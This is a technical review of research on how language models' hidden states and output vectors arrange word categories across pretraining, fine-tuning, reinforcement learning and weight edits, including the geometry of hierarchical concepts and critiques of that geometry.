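Early in training, the hidden states were arranged by shared attributes, almost perfectly in some models. In the largest model, this pattern was clear after 30 passes over the data. By 10,000 passes it had weakened, and the arrangement was close to one that depends only on the answer. Both the early pattern and the later shift were stronger in larger models, so limited capacity did not cause the early pattern.

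If all inputs with the same answer share one point, we can calculate the between-category share for both ideal patterns. When similarity depends on shared attributes, each hidden state is like the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. With two colours and four shapes, the colour vectors have a variance of 1/2 and the shape vectors 3/4, so colour accounts for 0.5/1.25, or 40%, of the total. When all eight answers are equally far apart, colour accounts for 1/7, or 14%, as would any other division of the answers into two groups of four. The share can therefore stay well above zero after all the learned similarity has gone.

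The second language has simple sentences in which the object depends on the class of the subject and the class of the verb. There are ten classes of each, and some are much more common than others. In the third language, a position in a tree of brackets determines which earlier word matters. The structure strengthened and then weakened in both languages, although some remained at the end of training. The same happened when the study left out pairs of inputs with the same answer, so the early pattern did not come only from such inputs gathering together.

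The simplest language suggests a possible way to close the gap in the co-occurrence account. Although each complete input has only one answer, its parts can occur with several. "Dark red" and "light red" both occur in inputs with the answers RED_CIRCLE, RED_SQUARE, RED_TRIANGLE and RED_STAR, so training pushes the vectors of both shades in similar directions. *Structure Before Collapse* reproduced the rise and fall in a much simpler model, which only adds up the vectors of the input's parts and scales the sum to length 1. It proved that, under certain conditions, the first step of gradient descent moves this model towards the shared attributes, even though the lowest-loss state is the symmetric one. Without the scaling, the model kept the attribute structure to the end of training.

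### Why do real models end differently?

Real models differ from these experiments in at least three ways that could keep category structure from disappearing, and none of the experiments so far isolates any of them.

The artificial languages repeat the same examples thousands of times. Symmetry becomes dominant late in training, after the model has learned its training examples, and ordinary pretraining may never reach that stage. *Structure Before Collapse* leaves open what would happen if the model saw fresh data throughout training.

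Real models also have far fewer hidden dimensions than vocabulary tokens, so their hidden states lack the room for a symmetric arrangement. The artificial languages give some evidence that this matters. In the language with brackets, models with 8 and 16 dimensions kept more category structure than wider ones. But a symmetric arrangement of that language's 16 answers would fit in 15 dimensions, so a lack of room can't fully explain why the 16-dimensional models kept more structure.

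Real text also allows several continuations, especially after a short context, so the information floor requires some spread to remain. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* adds that a model still needs information about categories to predict the next word, so complete symmetry would make its predictions worse. This explains why the share doesn't fall to zero. It is less clear why the share rises again after its minimum, which doesn't happen in Pythia-1B.

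Part of the difference may also come from the measurements. *Structure Before Collapse* grouped inputs by their own attributes and mainly measured the last layer, while Abrahao grouped contexts by their next token and measured the second-to-last layer. In the artificial languages, attribute structure could remain visible in earlier layers after it weakened in the last one.

### The shape of the whole space

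Another way to follow pretraining is to ignore categories and measure how many directions the hidden states use. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, did this for Pythia and OLMo 2 models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ran passages of web text through each checkpoint, kept the last token's final hidden state, and computed the effective rank:

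effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ

The λᵢ are the variances along the cloud's main directions, so pᵢ is the fraction of the variance along direction i. The effective rank, like the participation ratio, is 2 for variances of 4 and 4. For variances of 4 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.65.

Li and colleagues found three phases in both families. During the learning-rate warmup, when the updates gradually get larger, the hidden states quickly collapsed onto a few dominant directions, and the models produced repetitive text. In the second phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold. In the third, it fell again as variance concentrated along the strongest directions. In OLMo 2 7B, further growth and contraction followed later in training.

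The phases roughly matched changes in what the Pythia models could do. Towards the end of the expansion, their probabilities agreed most closely with counts of short word sequences in the training text. Most of the improvement on factual questions came afterwards, during the contraction.

It is tempting to match these phases to the category trajectory, with the late contraction corresponding to the late tightening. But a lower effective rank can mean either tighter or looser categories. Suppose a two-dimensional space in which categories differ only along the first direction and their members vary only along the second:

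| Variance between categories | Variance within categories | Effective rank | Between-category share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.65 | 0.20 |

The last two rows have the same effective rank, but one shows tightening and the other loosening. Li and colleagues report the late contraction in real models including Pythia-1B, yet Pythia-1B's between-category share kept falling. Measuring the effective rank and the category share on the same checkpoints and hidden states would show how they are related, but nobody has published such a comparison.

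Variance can concentrate in a few strong directions while information the model needs for a task remains in the others. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions of Pythia-1B's hidden states, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225. When they removed those ten instead, accuracy was 0.849.

### When word categories appear in the output matrix

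In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested when the token vectors in the output (unembedding) matrix begin to distinguish 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a linear classifier on two-thirds of the vectors and tested it on the rest. They called a category decodable once the classifier's accuracy stayed at or above 0.55 (chance is 0.5) and at least 0.05 above its starting value for three successive checkpoints.

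In Pythia-160M, median accuracy rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 of them made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512, with a range from steps 128 to 2,000.

A classifier could reach such scores by using differences in frequency between categories, so He and colleagues also trained one on properties such as a token's frequency, its length and the length of its output vector. This classifier predicted some categories well early in training, and the one trained on the full vectors had a higher median accuracy only from step 512. By step 1,000, accuracy for all 35 categories was also higher than for random sets of similar tokens and for labels shuffled among similar tokens. Keeping variants such as "dog" and "Dog" in the same half of the test lowered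 the final median only slightly, to 0.841.

The hidden states may separate the categories earlier than these dates, because the output matrix can lag behind them. When He et al. decoded Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 with the output matrix from step 1,000, the loss on text in nine languages fell by 1.50 nats. In Pythia-6.9B, a classifier distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, when the model's own choice between verb forms was still at chance.

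They also looked for the period in which the output matrix changes most, using several measures of how its main directions grow, shrink and rotate. In Pythia this was between steps 512 and 1,600, which includes the end of the learning-rate warmup at step 1,430. In OLMo 2 7B the largest changes came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but they weren't clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

The step at which the median direction in the output matrix is strongest depends partly on the training settings. In small models with 31 million parameters, this peak came at step 64. Quadrupling only this matrix's learning rate moved the peak to step 32, and quartering it moved the peak to step 128. Halving the warmup made no difference on the available checkpoints. The final losses of all these models were within 0.06 nats of each other, so an earlier peak didn't produce a noticeably better model.

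### When the loss is most sensitive to a concept

Good classification shows that a concept is present but not whether training is still acting on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, addressed this with a measure they call Concept Energy. It uses the gradient g, a vector that gives the direction in which a small change to a hidden state would increase the loss fastest. They trained a linear classifier for each concept, took the k directions it relies on as the concept's subspace, and calculated the fraction of the squared gradients inside it:

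π = Σ ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ ‖g‖²

The columns of U are the k directions, and the sums run over positions in a text. In a space with d dimensions, a random subspace of the same size would capture k/d on average. A control classifier learns random labels for the same words, which shows how much of the result comes from merely memorising words. Concept Energy is the difference between the two on a logarithmic scale:

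Concept Energy = log₂(π / (k/d)) − log₂(π_control / (k/d))

For parts of speech in Pythia-410M, k is 15 and d is 1,024, so a random subspace would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradients. From step 64 onwards, the median Concept Energy for parts of speech was 0.38. Since 2^0.38 ≈ 1.30, the subspace captured about 30% more of the squared gradients than its control did. For noun categories, the median was 0.20, or about 15% more.

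Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B at 19 checkpoints. Five of their 12 concepts are statistics of how often words and word sequences occur, four concern grammar, and three concern meaning (names, noun categories and verb categories). In the first 32 steps, the values were close to zero and 55–59% of them were positive, compared with 87–90% from step 64 onwards. Most of the grammatical and meaning-related concepts in Pythia-1B peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed positive. Several of the word statistics rose again late in training.

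They also tested whether the peak comes before the fastest improvement in classification, again measured against a control. Using the first clear peak, it did for 11 of 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and nine of 12 in Pythia-1B. Using the highest peak, it did for eight and seven. Using the point at which half of the total positive energy has accumulated, it did for only four in each model, and in three cases classification improved first. The definition matters so much because nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. The evidence supports early sensitivity to many concepts better than a fixed order of events.

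High Concept Energy means that small changes along the classifier's directions have an unusually large effect on the loss. It doesn't mean that the category is tight or that the model uses the concept. If training pushes different birds opposite ways along these directions, the energy can be high while the birds spread out.

### The timings compared

The table converts steps to tokens at 2.1 million per step, except for OLMo 2 7B, whose steps are about twice as large.

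| Event | Model | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-category share jumps | Pythia | 32–64 | 67–134 million |
| Share of positive Concept Energy values rises most | Pythia 410M and 1B | 32–64 | 67–134 million |
| Between-category share peaks | Pythia | 64–512 | 0.13–1.1 billion |
| Between-category share is high at the first trained checkpoint | OLMo 2 1B | by about 500 | about 1 billion |
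| Concept Energy peaks for most grammatical and meaning-related concepts | Pythia 1B | 64–1,000 | 0.13–2.1 billion |
| Median WordNet category becomes decodable | Pythia 1B | 512 | 1.1 billion |
| All 35 WordNet categories are decodable | Pythia 160M | by 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Output matrix changes most | Pythia | 512–1,600 | 1.1–3.4 billion |
| Learning-rate warmup ends | Pythia | 1,430 | 3.0 billion |
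| Between-category share reaches its minimum | Pythia | 4,000–32,000 | 8–67 billion |
| Between-category share reaches its minimum | OLMo 2 1B | about 10,000 | 21 billion |
| Output matrix changes most | OLMo 2 7B | 9,000–28,000 | about 40–120 billion |

Measurements of hidden states, gradients and output vectors all place the formation of categories in about the first 1% of Pythia's training. The early checkpoints are at powers of two, so two events dated to the same checkpoint could be a factor of two apart in training steps. The measurements are also not fully independent, because they all come from the same family of models, trained on the same text in the same order.

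The between-category share jumps well before the output matrix distinguishes WordNet categories better than simple facts about the tokens do. This may be because the output matrix lags, because the first groups reflect frequency more than meaning, or both. Wang and colleagues found that Pythia-1B's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 128 and Pythia-410M's at step 256, both within the period when the category share peaks. The formula for the first steps also gives frequent tokens larger updates, because their n_c is larger. Repeating Abrahao's shuffle among tokens of similar frequency at steps 64 to 512 would show how much of the early peak is due to frequency alone.

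## What do fine-tuning, post-training and direct weight edits change?

Pretraining never rewards tight categories directly, because its loss depends only on the predicted tokens, but later training can. Contrastive fine-tuning, which trains a model to give matched examples similar vectors, has raised cluster purity by up to 16 percentage points. Weight edits chosen for their effect on purity have raised neighbourhood purity by 1 to 3 points. For instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, the best evidence covers only the overall spread of the hidden states, which can't show whether categories tightened.

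### Rewarding similarity directly

Contrastive fine-tuning starts from pairs of examples that ought to have similar vectors. For a vector x with partner y, a common form of the loss is

loss = −ln [ exp(cos(x, y)/τ) / Σ_z exp(cos(x, z)/τ) ]

The sum runs over y and all the other vectors in the same batch, and τ is a small constant. Suppose τ is 0.05, the partner has a cosine of 0.80 with x, and there is only one other vector. If that vector has a cosine of 0.75 with x, the loss is 0.31. If its cosine falls to 0.60, the loss is 0.02. Adding the same amount to both cosines leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss falls only when x gets closer to its partner relative to the other vectors, which is tightening as measured by cosine.

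Li, Kteich and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models*, applied this to BERT-large, a model that fills in masked words using the text on both sides. To get a vector for "sparrow", they masked the word in up to 500 Wikipedia sentences, took the final hidden state at each mask, and averaged these states. They dropped any sentence whose vector had nearest neighbours that all came from sentences for the same word, because such a sentence probably describes something peculiar to that word.

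They had two ways of finding pairs. The first uses BERT's own neighbourhoods. For each masked sentence, they listed the words hidden in its five nearest neighbours, and they paired two sentences if their lists were similar enough:

overlap = Σ_c min(n₁(c), n₂(c)) / Σ_c max(n₁(c), n₂(c)) ≥ 0.5

Here n₁(c) and n₂(c) count how often word c occurs in each list. If one list is "wren, wren, robin, crow, finch" and the other is "wren, robin, robin, crow, finch", the overlap is 4/6, so the sentences form a pair. The second way uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "guns are dangerous". It pairs sentences that mention the same property, as long as ConceptNet lists that property for the words they apply it to.

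The table gives cluster purity in per cent, averaged over ten k-means runs, on two sets of words that people had sorted into categories.

| Vectors | 5,321 words, 56 categories | 402 words, 21 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 61.3 | 48.2 |
| Linear map of the original vectors, pairs from neighbourhoods | 76.3 | 54.9 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, pairs from neighbourhoods | 76.8 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, pairs from ConceptNet | 77.4 | 57.9 |

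The method in the second row leaves BERT unchanged and only multiplies its vectors by one learned matrix. It gains 15.0 points on the larger set, compared with 15.5 for fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs, and 6.7 on the smaller set, compared with 9.1. Most of the category structure was therefore already in the original vectors, but ordinary distances did not reflect it. Deflation has a similar effect, but here training determined which directions to keep.

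### Rewarding a correct label

A classifier's loss depends on whether its output layer can separate the labels. The loss can be low even if the points for each label form a long row, as long as the rows are parallel and far enough apart, so fine-tuning a classifier needn't bring points with the same label closer together.

In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, to decide whether a verb is literal ("swallowed the seed") or metaphorical ("swallowed the insult"). They removed every training example for 30 verbs, then tested the model on those verbs and on 30 verbs it had seen in training. For each test sentence, they found the verb's ten nearest neighbours among the training examples and computed the share with the same label.

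| | Verbs seen in fine-tuning | Held-out verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.789 | 0.690 |
| Verb masked | 0.638 | 0.624 |

Random neighbours would score about 0.50. Because 26% of the training examples are metaphorical, they would match a metaphorical test sentence 26% of the time and a literal one 74% of the time. The test sets contain about half of each.

The seen verbs could score higher partly because a test sentence's neighbours contain the same verb. "Face" is metaphorical in 91% of its training examples, so a test sentence surrounded by other uses of "face" would usually share their label. But if every neighbour were a random use of the same verb, the metaphor rates of these 30 verbs would give an average purity of only about 0.61, so the model must also be grouping uses by label. The held-out verbs don't appear as verbs in the training examples, so their score of 0.690 means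 that the model puts metaphorical uses of a new verb near metaphorical uses of other verbs. Masking the verb nearly closes the gap between seen and held-out verbs, which suggests that most of the seen verbs' advantage comes from the verb itself.

Kurtyigit and colleagues report no purity for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, so these figures don't show that fine-tuning tightened anything. Even an increase in purity would apply only to the categories METAPHORICAL and LITERAL, which cut across ordinary concepts. Fine-tuning could tighten both by separating metaphorical uses of "swallow" from literal ones.

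### Rewarding any word that fits

Next-token training treats synonyms as errors. If the text reads "The sparrow landed on the fence", training penalises the model as much for giving probability to "railing" as for giving it to "Tuesday". In two papers, overlapping groups at Stanford replace the single correct token with a set of interchangeable words.

Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, did this for nouns in Llama-3-8B. They took synonyms or more general terms ("dessert" for "cake") from either WordNet or the instruction-tuned version of the model. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, extended the idea to verbs and adjectives without a dictionary. At each suitable word, they took the model's 100 most probable tokens. They then either kept up to ten that had the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with the original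 word, or had the instruction-tuned model choose. The sets therefore come from groupings the model already has, and the training can only reinforce these.

The two papers also use different losses. For a set S of acceptable words, they are

Iyer and colleagues: −(1/|S|) Σ_{t∈S} ln p(t)

Zhang and colleagues: −ln Σ_{t∈S} p(t)

Suppose S contains "fence" and "railing":

| p(fence) | p(railing) | Average of the logarithms | Logarithm of the sum |
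|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.305 | 0.305 | 1.19 | 0.49 |

The first loss pushes the model to make every word in the set about equally probable. The second depends only on the set's total probability, so the model can still give the most probability to the word that fits best.

There is a reason to expect the second loss to pull hidden states together. Let w_t be the output vector for token t, and P the total probability of the set. The direction in which the final hidden state h should move to reduce the loss fastest is

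Σ_{t∈S} (p_t/P) w_t − Σ_v p_v w_v

where the second sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In ordinary training, the first term is just the vector for the word that came next, so a context that continues with "fence" and one that continues with "railing" move towards different vectors. With concept targets, both move towards a mixture of the two. However, this concerns the hidden states just before the words, and neither paper reports whether these states, or the words' own, became tighter.

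Iyer and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour. They compared models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. When they tested models on a different kind of text from the training data, a concept-trained model had the best relative perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons. But they trained 32 concept models and only eight ordinary next-token models, so the concept models had more chances to come first. Results were mixed after further fine-tuning on seven benchmarks. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a next-token model scored 0.872, higher than almost all the concept models. Several concept models scored about 0.35, close to guessing among three answers. Because runs differed so much, these results can't establish that concept targets help.

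Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained nine base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 8,000 short passages, three times each. They then compared the cosine between two sentences' vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. Each sentence's vector was the mean of its final hidden states. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for four of the models. The last column gives the range across each model's four versions after later contrastive fine-tuning.

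| Model | Original | Next-token training | Concept training | Random word sets | All four after contrastive tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 46.8 | 80.4–80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 82.0–82.4 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 42.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 | 18.9 | 79.6–80.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 48.6 | 49.0 | 50.4 | 41.7 | 79.8–80.5 |

Concept training produced higher correlations with human ratings than ordinary next-token training on the same text in all nine models, by about 0.5 to 4.3 points. Replacing the synonyms with random words made the correlations much worse, so the gain depends on the words being related. To test whether the gain came simply from more emphasis on nouns, verbs and adjectives, the researchers gave these words extra weight in ordinary next-token training. This lowered perplexity on those words more than concept training did, but the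 correlation with human ratings was lower than with concept training.

K-means also sorted texts by topic more accurately in three of four clustering tasks, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. Results on the fourth task were too noisy to tell the methods apart. These tasks are the study's closest measure of neighbourhoods, but they cluster whole texts, so they don't show whether "sparrow" moved closer to "wren". Accuracy also improved on questions about science and facts, but stayed the same on common-sense questions. Perplexity over all tokens was 1 to 2 points higher than after ordinary training on the same text, and about the same as in the original models.

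Supervising one word per passage raised the correlation about as much as supervising all the words. The training may therefore adjust the hidden states in a general way, rather than teach the model which words are interchangeable.

The later contrastive tuning used 50,000 sets of three sentences: a starting sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. It raised every model's score by far more than concept training had. Across all nine models, versions of the same model had differed by up to 30 points and now differed by less than one. Even the version of Qwen 3 1.7B trained on random word sets caught up with the others, rising from 18.9 to 79.9. The random sets had evidently rearranged its hidden states without destroying the information needed to compare sentences. A developer who plans to finish with contrastive tuning therefore has little reason to do concept training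 first, at least for this task.

### Instruction tuning, preferences and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank of the hidden states during the post-training of Tülu 3.1 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

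They explain the rise during DPO by the form of the loss. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it is

loss = −ln [ exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) ]

where r is a scaled measure of how much more probable the model now makes a response than it did before this stage. This is the contrastive loss with a single wrong alternative, and contrastive training also increases the effective rank in image models. But the two losses compare different things. One compares distances between vectors, and the other compares the probabilities of whole responses. A model can make the preferred response more probable without moving any two bird words closer together.

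The fall in effective rank during reinforcement learning came with less varied answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the trained model solved more problems than its predecessor when each had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when each had 256. Reinforcement learning may therefore have concentrated the model on solutions it could already find and made rarer ones less likely. Variety among answers and tightness among words are separate properties, so these results do not show that the smaller effective rank means concepts contracted.

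As in pretraining, a change in effective rank could accompany either tighter or looser categories. Li and colleagues didn't measure category tightness, and there may be no published measurement of it before and after these three stages. The checkpoints they used would be enough for one, which would run the same categorised words through each checkpoint and compare silhouettes and CDNV. Changing the text around the words could also move the hidden states, so every stage would need the same templates, both with and without chat formatting.

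### Training a model to erase distinctions

If training can tighten categories, it should also be able to destroy them. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, tried to destroy them in Llama-3.2-1B. They collected WordNet example sentences for various senses of "break", "cut", "run" and "play", and for related words such as "track" and "turn". They kept the 284 sentences in which the word was a single token. They then put a false definition of the word, "to go to an aquarium", before each sentence and trained the model on the result.

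The training changed only a low-rank adapter. This method leaves each chosen weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

The team trained a series of increasingly strong adapters. Every word received the same definition, so the training pushed the model to remove the differences between "cut" and "play" as well as those between the senses of "cut". If this succeeded, all the points would end up about equally far apart, with no groups.

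To detect this, Ashoff and Rodu used a topological test, which tracks how points connect as the permitted distance between them grows. In state 3 of the earlier example, the six words are on a line at 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. At a distance of 1, they join into two groups of three, which merge only at a distance of 3. The merging distances are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the 3 is the gap between the two clusters. If neighbouring words were all 1 apart, every merger would happen at a distance of 1. The test also records the distances at which each loop forms and fills in.

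The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw many random subsamples of points from each of the two spaces, and record the distances at which groups merge and loops form and fill.
2. Rescale these records and turn each into a curve, so that the test responds to the pattern of connections and not to absolute size. State 4, which is state 3 enlarged four times and shifted, would give the same pattern.
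3. Compare the curves from the two spaces with an energy statistic. It is large when curves from different spaces differ more than curves from the same space:

   T ∝ 2 E‖λ₁ − λ₂‖ − E‖λ₁ − λ₁′‖ − E‖λ₂ − λ₂′‖

Here λ₁ and λ₁′ are curves from the first space, and λ₂ and λ₂′ are curves from the second. The test then shuffles the curves between the two spaces many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

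As the adapters became more aggressive, the hidden states looked less like the original model's and more like a set of equally distant points. Two other ways of comparing the curves showed the same trend, but the energy statistic detected weaker adapters than they did.

The direction of the change is more convincing than its statistical significance. All the curves for one model come from overlapping subsamples of the same 284 sentences, so drawing more subsamples could make even a trivial difference significant. Training another adapter on the same sentences with correct definitions would separate the effect of the false meanings from the effect of training on any text of this form. The test also doesn't use labels. If training moved "sparrow" into the tools and "hammer" into the animals without changing the overall arrangement of points, the curves would be the same. The test can therefore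 detect that groups are disappearing, but a measure such as neighbourhood purity is needed to tell which concepts have merged.

### Writing tighter categories into the weights

Golnari and Sanei skipped gradient training and edited weights specifically to improve the arrangement of categories. In their method, one language model, the analyst, chooses changes to another, the target. The loop goes through the target layer by layer:

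1. Run a list of words through the target in a fixed template, and measure purity, silhouette, anisotropy and several other properties of the hidden states at this layer.
2. Give the analyst a short written summary, including the most mixed pairs of categories and the words with the lowest purity. The analyst never sees the weights.
3. Ask it for up to four operations, such as stretching the space along the line between two category centres, or rescaling some of the directions of largest variance. Together they form one map, T(h) = hA + b.
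4. Apply the map temporarily and check its effects. If it passes, write it into the layer's feedforward weights and check again.
5. Move to the next layer, and measure it with all the earlier edits in place.

Step 4 needs a weight change ΔW that reproduces the map's effect. Let the rows of K be the inputs to the last feedforward matrix for a sample of tokens, and the rows of R the changes the map would make to those tokens' hidden states. Ridge regression finds the ΔW that minimises

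‖K ΔWᵀ − R‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term asks for the right changes and the second for small weights. The solution takes a single calculation:

ΔWᵀ = (KᵀK + λI)⁻¹ KᵀR

An edit normally had to raise purity and silhouette by a combined total of at least 0.01. In one recorded case, purity at a layer rose from 0.578 to 0.584 and silhouette from 0.031 to 0.037, a combined gain of 0.012. If no proposed edit reached the threshold, a relaxed rule allowed smaller gains, and most of the analyst's accepted edits passed only under that rule. Other limits kept the weight change below 10% and restricted how much the next-token probabilities could change. Perplexity on 24 guard sentences could rise by at most 2% per edit and 5% in total.

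The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B as the analyst and tested two targets, each with three random splits of the data. For the final test, Golnari and Sanei set aside three sentence templates and a fifth of the words in each category, so neither the analyst nor the regression had used them. The table also includes a simple rule that stretches the most mixed pairs of categories without an analyst. The last two columns give the change in perplexity on 476 other sentences and the largest change in accuracy, up or down, on three benchmarks.

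| Target and method | Purity | Silhouette | Perplexity | Largest accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, analyst | +0.020 to +0.029 | +0.024 to +0.048 | +6.5% to +8.7% | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, simple rule | +0.016 to +0.029 | +0.011 to +0.016 | +8.1% to +8.3% | 0.015 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, analyst | +0.010 to +0.012 | +0.016 to +0.027 | +6.5% to +8.2% | 0.015 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, simple rule | +0.009 to +0.015 | +0.017 to +0.022 | +4.7% to +9.2% | 0.040 |

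With eight neighbours per word, a purity gain of 0.025 means one extra correct neighbour for every five words, and a gain of 0.01 means one for every 12 or 13. The effect is small but consistent, with purity rising at 150 of the 156 layers in the six models the analyst edited, including unedited layers. In five of six runs, the gain was at least as large on new words in the original template as on the original words. New templates reduced the gain in all three Qwen runs, so the edits depended more on the template than on the words.

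An increase in both purity and silhouette counts as tightening, but part of the increase may come from weaker dominant directions. Golnari and Sanei measured purity and silhouette with cosine distance. Anisotropy fell in every run, and most of the analyst's edits that passed the strict threshold rescaled high-variance directions. The edits may therefore have worked partly like a mild deflation built into the weights. Deflating both the original and edited models, then comparing them, would show how much of the gain remains.

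The edits made the models clearly worse at next-token prediction. Perplexity rose by 6.5–8.7%, which adds about 0.06–0.08 nats per token to the loss. In nearly every run it rose more than it did on the 24 guard sentences, so the procedure had partly fitted its edits to those sentences. The models also preferred true statements over plausible false ones less confidently, although they didn't change which they preferred more often.

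The benchmark changes were within sampling error, but each benchmark had only 200 questions per run. The standard error was about 3.5 percentage points, so a real loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Accuracy rose on a task that asked the models to name a word's category, in all six runs for the words used in editing and in five of the six for new words.

It is unclear whether the analyst is necessary. Its edits disturbed the next-token probabilities less than the default rule did, but two better-tuned versions of the rule matched or beat its purity on Qwen while raising perplexity by only 1–3%. The analyst still improved silhouette more. Its choices depended on what the summary contained. When the summary gave only purity and silhouette information, purity on SmolLM2 fell in all three runs.

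Golnari and Sanei also had each of five models act as analyst for the other four. Purity rose in 16 of the 20 pairs, and the target model was effectively unchanged in the other four. Accuracy on one science benchmark fell in 11 of those 16 pairs. A count at least that high would occur about one time in ten if rises and falls were equally likely. With 16 categories, purity usually fell, as described earlier. The summary listed only six of the 120 possible pairs of categories, and many of the words had several meanings.

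The layers had to be edited in order, because an edit to an early layer changes the input to every later one. A control experiment based every layer's edit on the original model and applied all the edits at once. Each edit had passed its tests alone, but once they were combined, the later ones were correcting hidden states the model no longer produced. The edits chosen by the analyst more than doubled perplexity. Those chosen by the simple rule left purity below that of the unedited model and cut sentence-completion accuracy by 20 to 26 percentage points.

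## How are concrete instances and abstract concepts arranged?

"Animal" is more abstract than "sparrow" because it is more general. "Hope" is more abstract than "hammer" because nobody can see or touch it. A word can be abstract in either sense without being abstract in the other:

| | Perceptible | Not perceptible |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | sparrow | hope |
| More general | animal | emotion |

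There is evidence that concepts are arranged regularly by how general they are. Broad divisions, such as plants against animals, account for more of the variation among word vectors than narrow ones, such as birds against fish. Phrases also tend to occupy smaller regions as they become more specific. The evidence that concepts are arranged by how perceptible they are is weaker. A change of context moves concrete words in more similar directions than abstract ones, but the correlation is modest.

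### Levels of generality at right angles

The best-known account of generality is *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025, first circulated in 2024), by Park, Choe and colleagues. It studies the output matrix, which contains an output vector for each token. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. Park and colleagues look for a vector for each concept, such as ANIMAL, that works in a similar way.

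Their idea is that some changes should leave others alone. A step from BIRD to FISH should change which kind of animal the model is likely to mention, but not how likely it is to mention an animal at all. The following vectors have this property:

- ANIMAL = (2, 0, 0, 0)
- BIRD = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- FISH = (2, 0, 1, 0)
- MAMMAL = (2, 0, 0, 1)

Moving a hidden state along BIRD − FISH = (0, 1, −1, 0) raises its inner product with BIRD, lowers its inner product with FISH, and doesn't change its inner product with ANIMAL. The step from parent to child, BIRD − ANIMAL = (0, 1, 0, 0), is also at a right angle to ANIMAL. The same can hold one level down, where SPARROW would equal BIRD plus a step in a new direction at a right angle to BIRD.

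The three categories are the corners of a triangle. In general, k categories form a simplex, a shape with k corners that needs k − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove this under the condition that the model can assign any set of probabilities to the categories, given the right context. If the categories didn't form a simplex, the model couldn't produce some of those probabilities. For example, if FISH were halfway between BIRD and MAMMAL, its score would always be the average of theirs, so no context could make it the most probable of the three.

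Before measuring any angles, Park and colleagues whiten the output vectors. They subtract the mean and rescale the space so that the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the output vector of token y, and the mean and covariance are computed over the whole vocabulary. They then compute each concept's vector from the whitened vectors of its words. Using categories from WordNet, they report finding the predicted right angles and simplices in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

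### The same angles from meaningless groups

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran this analysis on five groups of about 100 unrelated things each, for which the theory makes no prediction. They reported much the same right angles and simplices. An untrained output matrix, filled with random numbers, also produced both patterns for the animal categories.

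They trace the right angles to whitening and to the number of dimensions. Take a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in a space with six dimensions. In their idealised case, whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular, whatever they were before. Now invent a category, "blegg", that contains a, b and c, and a kind of blegg, "lant", that contains only a. If a concept's vector is the mean of its members, then

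BLEGG = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

LANT = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

BLEGG · (LANT − BLEGG) = 1/3 − 3/9 = 0

The vector from the parent to the child is at a right angle to the parent's vector, although both categories are nonsense. This example averages the members' vectors, which is closer to Park and colleagues' scaling. Golechha and colleagues add them instead, which gives an inner product of −2 rather than zero. With averaging, the right angle appears for every group and subgroup because one set contains the other. If a group has P letters, its mean has an inner product of 1/P both with itself and with the mean of any subgroup, so the difference between the two products is always zero.

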